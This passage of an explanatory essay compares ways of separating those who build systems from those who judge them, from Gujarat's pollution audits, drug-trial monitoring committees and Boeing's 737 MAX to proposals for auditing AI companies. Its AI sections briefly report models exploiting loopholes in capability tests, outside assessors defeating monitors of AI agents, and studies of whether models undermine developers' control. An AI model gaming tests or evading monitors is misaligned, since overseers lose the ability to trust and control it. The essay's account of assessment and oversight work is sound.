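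Suppose a company testing a new heart drug on 10,000 patients appoints a committee of heart specialists and at least one statistician. The company can pay them for committee work, but they should have no other continuing financial tie to it or its direct competitors. People with strong views about the drug are usually unsuitable too. The draft's rules are meant to exclude people who want the drug to fail as well as those who want it to succeed.

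The committee and the company agree on a written charter, ideally before the first patient enrols. It sets out when the committee will meet, what data it will see and what would justify stopping the trial early. The company may write the first version. Settling this in advance makes it harder for anyone to change the criteria for stopping after seeing early results.

During the trial, an independent statistician compares patients on the drug with those on the placebo and presents the results to the committee in a closed session. The company's staff can attend only an open session, which covers topics like recruitment and dropouts. The staff shouldn't see the comparison, even with the groups labelled only A and B. A separate blinded panel may decide whether a patient had a heart attack. The committee shouldn't decide this itself, because it knows which group is doing better.

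The committee can recommend stopping because the drug is doing harm, because it clearly works, or because the trial has little chance of showing a benefit. Under the FDA draft, stopping for harm usually requires less proof than stopping for benefit. Stopping for benefit requires strong evidence because every extra look at the data is another chance to be misled. If a committee looked five times at evenly spaced points and stopped as soon as the result passed the usual 5% test, a useless drug would have about a 14% chance of seeming to make a difference.

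Most meetings end with advice to continue. If the committee recommends stopping, the company makes the final decision and receives only the data it needs to make it. But the company must investigate safety advice and report to the regulator if it concludes that the drug may be causing serious unexpected harm. The regulator can also ask for the committee's records afterwards, so it could find out if the company had ignored a warning.

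Pfizer received such a warning in December 2006, during a trial of its cholesterol drug torcetrapib in about 15,000 patients. The committee had counted 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib with an older drug and 51 among those taking the older drug alone. By a rough calculation, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Pfizer stopped the trial at once and abandoned the drug. Days earlier, its chief executive had told investors that torcetrapib would be one of the most important drugs of its generation. He may well have believed it, since the company hadn't seen the comparison.

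A trial of the obesity drug Contrave showed that releasing interim results can give a much too favourable impression of a drug, even when the figures are accurate. In 2015, the drug's maker made public, through a patent, results from the first quarter of the trial. Patients on the drug had suffered 35 heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths, compared with 59 among patients on the placebo. By the halfway point, the totals were 90 and 102, so patients on the drug had suffered more of these events between the two counts (55 compared with 43).

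Committees can also object to what a company publishes. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective in a large American trial. The trial's monitoring board told the company and US health officials that it was worried the figure relied on outdated data. AstraZeneca published an updated figure of 76% within days. The difference was small, but without the board, outsiders could not have known that newer results existed.

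An obvious weakness of these committees is that the company usually chooses and pays them, just as Gujarat's plants chose and paid their auditors. Many members are academics who don't live on committee fees, which should make them less dependent on the company, but someone who sits on many committees may still want the next invitation. The torcetrapib committee gave its sponsor very bad news, but a death count leaves little room for leniency, and vaguer harms would be a harder test of a committee's independence.

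### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

In American aviation, by contrast, the government let the builder do much of its checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of a manufacturer's engineers to approve parts of a new aircraft on its behalf. Boeing paid its authorised engineers, and they worked among colleagues who were trying to finish the aircraft.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly by moving the tail's horizontal surface. During development, Boeing had raised the limit on each movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

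An international panel convened by the FAA reported in October 2019 that the agency hadn't known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the engineers who acted for the FAA. In its final report, in September 2020, the US House transportation committee described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot called the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Some of the engineers who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

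The House committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the engineers who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing could also lose money if regulators saw the MCAS software as new or important, because they would then be more likely to require simulator training on the MAX for pilots who already flew the older 737. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if those pilots needed that training.

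Delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes. Indonesian investigators also blamed poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency, and FAA managers had agreed to delegate much of the work. There was also a reasonable case for delegation. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft far better than the FAA's much smaller staff, and American airlines had become very safe while manufacturers did much of the checking. But the engineers' knowledge helped the FAA only if they passed it on.

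Congress changed the system in December 2020 without abolishing it. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, the FAA must approve the individual engineers who act for it, and manufacturers may not interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA must also review the assumptions behind certain critical features before delegating decisions about those features.

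In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the law found that Boeing had reorganised the management of these engineers, giving their bosses fewer chances to interfere. It also found that retaliation was still possible. The engineers remained Boeing employees, so the company could still affect their pay and careers.

In 2019, the FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft and took over the job itself. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing them in alternate weeks, with FAA staff issuing them in the others. If FAA staff regularly found more faults in their weeks than Boeing's staff found in theirs, that would suggest Boeing's staff were more lenient, provided nobody chose which aircraft came up in which week.

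### Independent assessors for self-driving cars

Under UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles first published in 2020, the company writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. An independent assessor then checks whether the argument is complete and the evidence supports it. The assessor can be an employee with enough independence from the development team. An employee brings an insider's knowledge, but the company still controls their career, as with Boeing's engineers.

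The standard is voluntary. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a national programme in which companies would have submitted independent assessments of their safety cases and safety management. Joining would also have been voluntary, so a company that expected a poor assessment could have stayed out.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a government minister must authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself, and the safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A named company is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The Act makes it a crime for that company to give false safety information or withhold important facts, and it provides for government inspectors to investigate incidents without assigning blame. Under such a law, Cruise would have taken a much greater risk by letting a video "speak for itself".

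Most of this system isn't yet in use, so its effect on how companies judge their own cars is unknown. The government's 2025 timetable allowed for small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and put the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

### Who chooses, pays, rechecks and stops

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who rechecks | Who can stop the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
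| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Nobody routinely | The regulator |
| Gujarat, experiment | Chance | A central pool | Engineering colleges | The regulator |
| Data monitoring committee | Usually the company | The company | The regulator can ask for records | The company or the regulator |
| Boeing before 2020 | Boeing, under FAA supervision | Boeing | The FAA, in part | The FAA |

Gujarat and American aviation each already had a separate body with the power to stop dangerous activity. Gujarat's regulator used that power often. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity at least once to about a tenth of the plants in the study. But it relied on auditors the plants had hired, just as the FAA relied on engineers Boeing employed. The experiment changed only the information the regulator received, not its powers, and the dirtiest plants reduced their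 pollution.

Data monitoring committees have almost the opposite design. The company keeps the formal power to stop its trial, while the committee controls the most important information until it has a reason to share it. This suggests that an independent source of information can matter more than an independent person making the final decision. The design probably works only if ignoring a warning has serious consequences. Pfizer would have faced regulators, lawsuits and more deaths if it had continued the trial.

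The effects of choosing an auditor and paying one are hard to separate, because the same party usually does both. The logic of the Gujarat experiment suggests that choosing matters at least as much as paying. A plant that paid a fixed fee to an auditor it couldn't choose or dismiss would have little influence over the report. Gujarat's present system works roughly this way, since plants still bear the cost. Rechecks may be the most useful part of the design for catching invented figures, but Gujarat left them out. The experiment can't show how much of the 80% improvement would remain without them.

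Separation also takes time. Gujarat's plants spent three more years under the old system while the regulator waited for the court. Boeing's 737 MAX 7, the smallest MAX, first flew in 2018, and in July 2025 the company still didn't expect approval until 2026. Stricter checking is only part of the reason, because Boeing also had to redesign a system that keeps ice off the engines.

The knowledge lost through this separation is harder to measure. According to the FDA draft, defining independence too strictly can rule out the researchers who know most about a treatment, since most of them have worked with its maker at some point. The draft proposes that the company's experts explain the trial in open sessions, then leave before anyone discusses the results.

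That works when the committee can understand the data after a briefing. It is harder when an assessor needs months to learn a system. A textile plant takes about a day to sample, so Gujarat lost little by sending an auditor who didn't know the plant. Duflo and colleagues suggest random assignments that last longer than a year for work such as financial audits, where a newcomer first has to learn the client's books. However, auditor and client could then become too close.

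## Proposals to separate building from judging in AI

An outsider needs far longer to learn an AI company's systems than to sample a textile plant's waste water, and the company may have changed them by the time she has finished. Proposals for AI therefore differ in how much an assessor would get to know, as well as in how much control the developer would give up. This table lists them roughly in order of how much control the developer loses:

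| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who decides on access | Who controls publication | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team and board committee | The company | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| Contracted outside testers | The company | Often the company | The company | The testers, after company review | The company |
| Embedded assessment | The company, by agreement | Varies | The company | The assessors, after redactions | The company |
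| Licensed verifier (proposed) | The company, from an approved list | The company | The verifier, under its licence | Depends on the licence | The government, if a certificate is compulsory |
| Compulsory insurance (proposed) | The company | The company | The insurer, as a condition of cover | Usually nobody | The insurer, by refusing cover |
| Voluntary government testing | The government | The government | The company | The government | The company |
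| Government testing with legal powers | The government | The government | The law | The government | The government |

### Checks inside the company

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (listed as SpaceX in later statements) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of checks the companies accepted. First, internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack into systems they weren't meant to enter. An internal team then checks that the controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator checks again. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the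 company fixes what they find.

In three of the four layers, the company still judges itself. That can work, as when OpenAI's own testers stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. An internal audit team also helps, because it checks controls that other people designed. But both groups work for the same company and often own its shares, so they are in much the same position as the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA. A board committee can question the chief executive, but it knows only what people choose to tell it.

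The external auditor could add more, depending on who chooses it, what it may see and whether anyone outside the company reads its conclusions. The reported commitments don't specify any of this, and they originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and they will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

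Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. If the companies wait until their own deadlines, they will hire auditors a month before the standards exist. Since these are the companies' internal standards, an auditor could honestly report that a company had met them even if they were weak.

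The accord is voluntary. According to Mascellino, Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves, although the accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### Testers under contract

In most outside testing of AI models, the developer picks an organisation, gives it access to a version of the model for a few days or weeks, and decides what to do about the results. OpenAI has said that it uses outside testers partly for "additional protections against self-confirmation", a reason similar to the psychologists' argument about builders who test only what they expect to work.

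METR (2025) explained how OpenAI's right to review testers' publications affected its report on the method behind the gpt-oss risk estimates. METR's conclusions stayed the same, but OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI treats such drafts as confidential. METR had mentioned the differences while discussing how OpenAI followed up a METR recommendation to give clear criteria for its danger thresholds.

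Readers lost a way to check whether outside criticism had made any difference, although companies have ordinary reasons to keep drafts private and METR told readers about the change. A tester who expects this kind of review may also leave things out before anyone asks, and a list of edits would not show those omissions.

In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas it wants outsiders to assess and seven principles for how they should work. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Computer security researchers usually allow companies the same time, because describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. This reason for delay is weaker when an assessor finds that a model lies to users more often than the previous one did, because attackers gain little from knowing that and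 customers would want to know at once.

Developers also argue that outsiders often don't know how to test their models properly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes this case. A model's score depends partly on how long it may work and on its harness, the surrounding software that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it try again. When AISI raised the limit in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A tester with a simple harness and a low token limit would have thought the model much less dangerous than it was.

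Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take people about 13 hours. After reviewers found that some of the successes came from exploiting loopholes in the tests, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

Both examples come from outside evaluators who handled the problem well, so they are better evidence that testing is difficult than that outsiders can't do it. OpenAI's advice is not simply self-serving, since testers who follow it will usually find more dangerous abilities. But OpenAI also warns that in tests of safeguards, giving the simulated attacker too large a budget can exaggerate a problem. The warning may be true, but a company would also like its testers to believe it.

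OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models, and asks those who measure capabilities to run at least one baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent. This is an easy way to narrow the knowledge gap between developer and evaluators, but evaluators who rely on a developer's tools and advice may miss the same problems the developer does.

### Assessors inside the building

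Embedded assessment is meant to close the knowledge gap by letting outsiders work inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting assessors use a company's internal systems, question its staff and read its documents, usually in its offices. Nuclear plants, banks and meat producers already have on-site inspections.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the cause of the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Other dangers depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use the model. An outsider who can only send the model questions can't check that.

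Two such assessments had taken place by the time Charnock and colleagues wrote. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

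The first assessment is good evidence that an outsider with access can find flaws that insiders missed. Anthropic's own staff might have found the same flaws if they had spent three weeks attacking the system, but apparently they hadn't.

Charnock and colleagues want future assessments to run continuously. Evaluators would get whatever they asked for unless the developer had a specific reason to refuse, and they would publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, and the evaluators would tell readers if a redaction affected their conclusions. Serious concerns would go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government if nobody had dealt with them. The developer would still decide whether to release the model.

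The developers' best objection to embedding evaluators is probably the risk to trade secrets. An evaluator who works in the office for months may see plans that are unrelated to safety but valuable to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take out of the building and making them wait before taking certain jobs. Embedding evaluators also has a security advantage, because examining an unreleased model on the company's premises is safer than sending it elsewhere.

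Companies may also fear that evaluators will find something embarrassing or unlawful. Such a discovery would harm the company, but the public seems to have little reason to protect it from that harm.

Working inside a company could also make evaluators too friendly with its staff. In the earlier invented example of bias and noise, the insider's average squared error was 13, and the outsider's was 16 because poor access gave him a spread of 4. If working inside the company cut the outsider's spread to 2.5, he would judge better than the insider unless new friendships gave him a bias of more than about 2.6 points. In this example, embedding is worth a limited loss of detachment.

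### OpenAI's pilot and the argument over access

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

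In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace. OpenAI must also approve Transluce's staff for the pilot, and it decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

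Transluce controls what its report concludes, although OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information. It can also examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This is an important gap because many of the companies' own staff worry most about unreleased models. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a bad result would reach people other than the managers responsible, but not the public.

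Refusing payment removes Transluce's most obvious financial stake, but Transluce will still need OpenAI's agreement for further work when it writes its verdict. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 and haven't settled the details.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a longer pilot, in which six of its staff would work within OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Apollo can't freely publish what OpenAI employees tell it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI must formally confirm such information unless Apollo can establish it independently.

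If an engineer mentioned over lunch that a monitor had been switched off for a weekend, Apollo could report this only if it found the gap in the logs or OpenAI confirmed it. Otherwise, it could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over the testimony of its employees, who may already be cautious after OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers.

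Critics said the pilot fell well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

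OpenAI's Lama Ahmad wrote that the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive research tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that OpenAI expected to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Starting small is a reasonable way to test new security arrangements, but it is harder to accept as the full explanation because Altman had promised something larger two months earlier.

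*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained publicly that OpenAI was treating "one part of one model's training" as everything Apollo had agreed to assess. OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

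The November announcements partly support Apollo. They listed four questions, and only one was whether training had encouraged models to undermine control. The others concerned tests, use inside the company, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. But the announcements also described a two-stage assessment with access to "selected" models, so the first stage could be read more narrowly. Outsiders would need to see the agreement to know who is right.

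The dispute shows why it was useful for Apollo to insist on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, readers might have learned months later that Apollo had found no evidence of sabotage, but not how little it had been able to examine.

### What AEF-1 counts as independent

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI, has tried to write down the conditions an independent evaluation needs, which it calls AEF-1. Transluce will use them to document its work at OpenAI. As Adan and colleagues summarise them, evaluators should at least be able to ask the model whatever they like, and ideally examine its internal workings. They should have enough time and computing power to explore unexpected results, and should control what they test, how they test it and how they present the findings. The developer must not control the evaluator's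 organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that these rules leave large loopholes. The AEF-1 checklist covers work for the developer or a direct competitor only during the evaluation, not a job that ended a month earlier or one that starts a month later. By contrast, *PNAS*, a leading scientific journal, treats interests from the previous four years as relevant.

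In one of Bak-Coleman's examples, a recent OpenAI employee joined METR and worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI, but the checklist for that report didn't show this. In the other, METR assessed in November 2026 how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. One of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR could correctly answer "no" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman learned about the job talks from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist required.

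AEF-1 also doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator, although it requires evaluators to disclose any stake a competitor holds in them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and OpenAI presumably knew about the investment. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report cited by Mowshowitz. An assessor could therefore have ties both to a company that would benefit from a harsh verdict and to one that would benefit from a mild one, and these ties wouldn't necessarily cancel out.

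Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't address evaluators' hope of future access and lets their donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In an earlier post, he argued that the Forum's members have substantial ties to the industry through wealthy donors, those donors' foundations, and staff who move between the members and the industry.

These gaps matter, but while the examples show that the rules failed to ask about some ties, they don't show that those ties changed any verdicts. The report on Anthropic was uncomfortable for the company. According to NPR, it raised concerns about how close leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and some people called for new regulation in response. The report might have been even harsher without the job talks, but nobody can tell from reading it.

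Asking about past and future jobs would take almost no effort. Excluding everyone with such ties would rule out many of the people who understand these systems, because they have often worked for the companies that build them. Bak-Coleman cites a compromise that American heart specialists use when they write guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the related recommendations. An AI evaluation team could similarly let a former employee explain the system and leave the conclusions to colleagues. OpenAI's rules for its pilot also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

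Even evaluators with no such ties may depend on someone else's equipment. Adan and colleagues examined 12 African AI evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the resources for running them had partial independence at most. Transluce is in a similar position at OpenAI, where it brings some of its own tests but uses the company's models, computers and desks.

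### Auditors and the laws that require them

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an auditing profession more like accountancy. Auditors would examine the whole AI company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how its managers make safety decisions, instead of one model at a time. They would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

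*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, she could rule out that the company had deceived her about anything important. The best AI assessments at the time reached the first level. The paper recommends the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and considers the top two not yet feasible. An AI "audit" therefore does not necessarily mean that someone has checked for fraud.

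To protect auditors' independence, it recommends standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. It also calls for other ways of paying auditors but doesn't recommend a specific one. A new body would inspect the auditors themselves and could withdraw their accreditation, as an American board has done for accountants since the scandals at Enron and other companies. This would be the closest AI equivalent of the rechecks in Gujarat, where plants' auditors reported much more honestly once someone other than the plants assigned, paid and rechecked them.

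*Frontier AI Auditing* has many authors who work for organisations that could sell or carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have a stake in persuading governments and companies that audits are necessary. That doesn't make them wrong, and the paper also proposes supervision that would inconvenience auditors.

Laws so far require much less. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. There are exceptions, for example if a company has looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one. Signing the code is voluntary and is one way for companies to show that they are complying with the EU's AI Act.

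Illinois's SB 315 goes further in one respect by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance" with the law's own requirements. Those requirements include publishing a safety framework that explains how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor can therefore check whether the company complied, which is different from deciding whether its models are safe. If the framework allows a 10% risk and the company stays within it, the public learns very little from a favorable audit report about whether 10% was acceptable.

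The developer also hires the auditor, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system, so a company could look for a firm that would write a lenient report. Charnock and colleagues quote no provision for assigning auditors at random or for having someone else repeat the auditor's work.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) noted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that lawmakers in Illinois and New York were considering bills with annual third-party audits. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to hire an auditor. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their use of outside evaluators, so a developer that uses none could comply by saying so.

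Bommasani and colleagues also recommended safe harbours, meaning legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, even if no developer invited them. Uninvited testers choose their own questions and publish without permission, so they depend less on the company than anyone it has hired. But a safe harbour would cover only what they can reach as ordinary users, which excludes the company's internal systems.

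### Licensed verifiers and compulsory insurance

Some writers want governments to license private organisations to verify that AI systems are safe. A government would set the results it wanted, such as a limit on the risk that a system helps someone make a biological weapon. Verifiers would design the tests, and each developer would choose and pay a licensed verifier. The government could withdraw a verifier's licence if its verdicts proved unreliable. Under this arrangement, specialists could update the tests much faster than a legislature could update a law.

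The risk of losing its licence would give the verifier a reason to resist pressure from its client, but only if the government could tell when a verdict was wrong. In Gujarat, the threat of disqualification did little good while nobody routinely rechecked the auditors' readings. Competition between verifiers could make matters worse if developers favoured lenient ones, as companies selling investments could favour lenient credit rating agencies. Assigning verifiers at random from the approved list would largely solve this, although each new verifier would have to learn the company's systems.

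Whether a verifier can stop a release depends on the law. If certification is voluntary, a developer that fails can launch anyway. A government could encourage developers to take part by offering certified companies some protection from lawsuits, but those companies would then bear less of the harm if the verifier made a mistake.

Insurance changes the assessor's stake more directly. An insurer loses money if the system causes harm, so it has a reason to demand access, ask awkward questions and charge careless developers more. If a law required developers to carry insurance, an insurer could stop a release by refusing cover, and no official would have to judge the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* asks governments to resolve insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require explicit cover from leading AI companies that sell to the state. It does not propose mandatory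 insurance for every developer.

The main weakness is that insurers limit what they will pay. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, which is an expected harm of $100 million a year. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million a year, so its financial incentive to insist on safety is one hundredth of the public's. A higher limit would help, but no private insurer could cover the worst disasters that AI researchers fear.

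Insurers also price risks from past claims. They have data on millions of car crashes, which is partly why their researchers could check Waymo's record so well. They would have plenty of claims for ordinary AI mistakes, such as a faulty medical answer or a deleted database, but almost none for catastrophes. Compulsory insurance is therefore likely to work best for frequent, moderate harms, which companies already have some reason to prevent.

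### Testing by governments

Government testers don't depend on a developer's fees, but they may still need its voluntary cooperation. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, American companies can give national security agencies early access to their models with the strongest hacking abilities. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the arrangement is voluntary and doesn't authorize the government to approve or block a launch.

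The public can't see how the government judges these models. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August the White House went through its evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but declined to publish it. The next month, a group of advocates asked Trump to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

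Keeping a hacking test secret can be justified, because attackers could learn from it and developers could train their models to pass it. The concern about training is weaker if developers have already seen the framework. The government could also publish its general criteria and withhold the test questions. Currently, outsiders can't tell whether a model that went through the process met a demanding standard or a very low one.

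Governments also have stakes in the outcome. An agency that wants to use a model's hacking abilities may be reluctant to see the developer restrict them, and a government that wants its companies to lead the world may not want to delay a launch. A government body can still be frank about a leading company, as Britain's AISI was when it published an unwelcome result about GPT-6 Astra. But AISI relied on OpenAI for access to the model before release.

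The EU has gone furthest towards separating the developer from the final decision. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it or appoint experts to do so, and order the company to restrict or withdraw it. These powers have applied since August 2026. Unlike the FDA, the Commission doesn't approve products before they go on sale, so it may not act until people are already using the model.

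A government that had to approve each model would need staff who understood it, and they would be hard to hire while AI companies were competing for the same people. The government might then rely on the developer's own engineers for most of the testing, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. Assessors working inside the company but reporting to the government could supply some of the missing expertise. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators should eventually be able to take serious, unresolved concerns to a government body, but only after other safeguards have failed.
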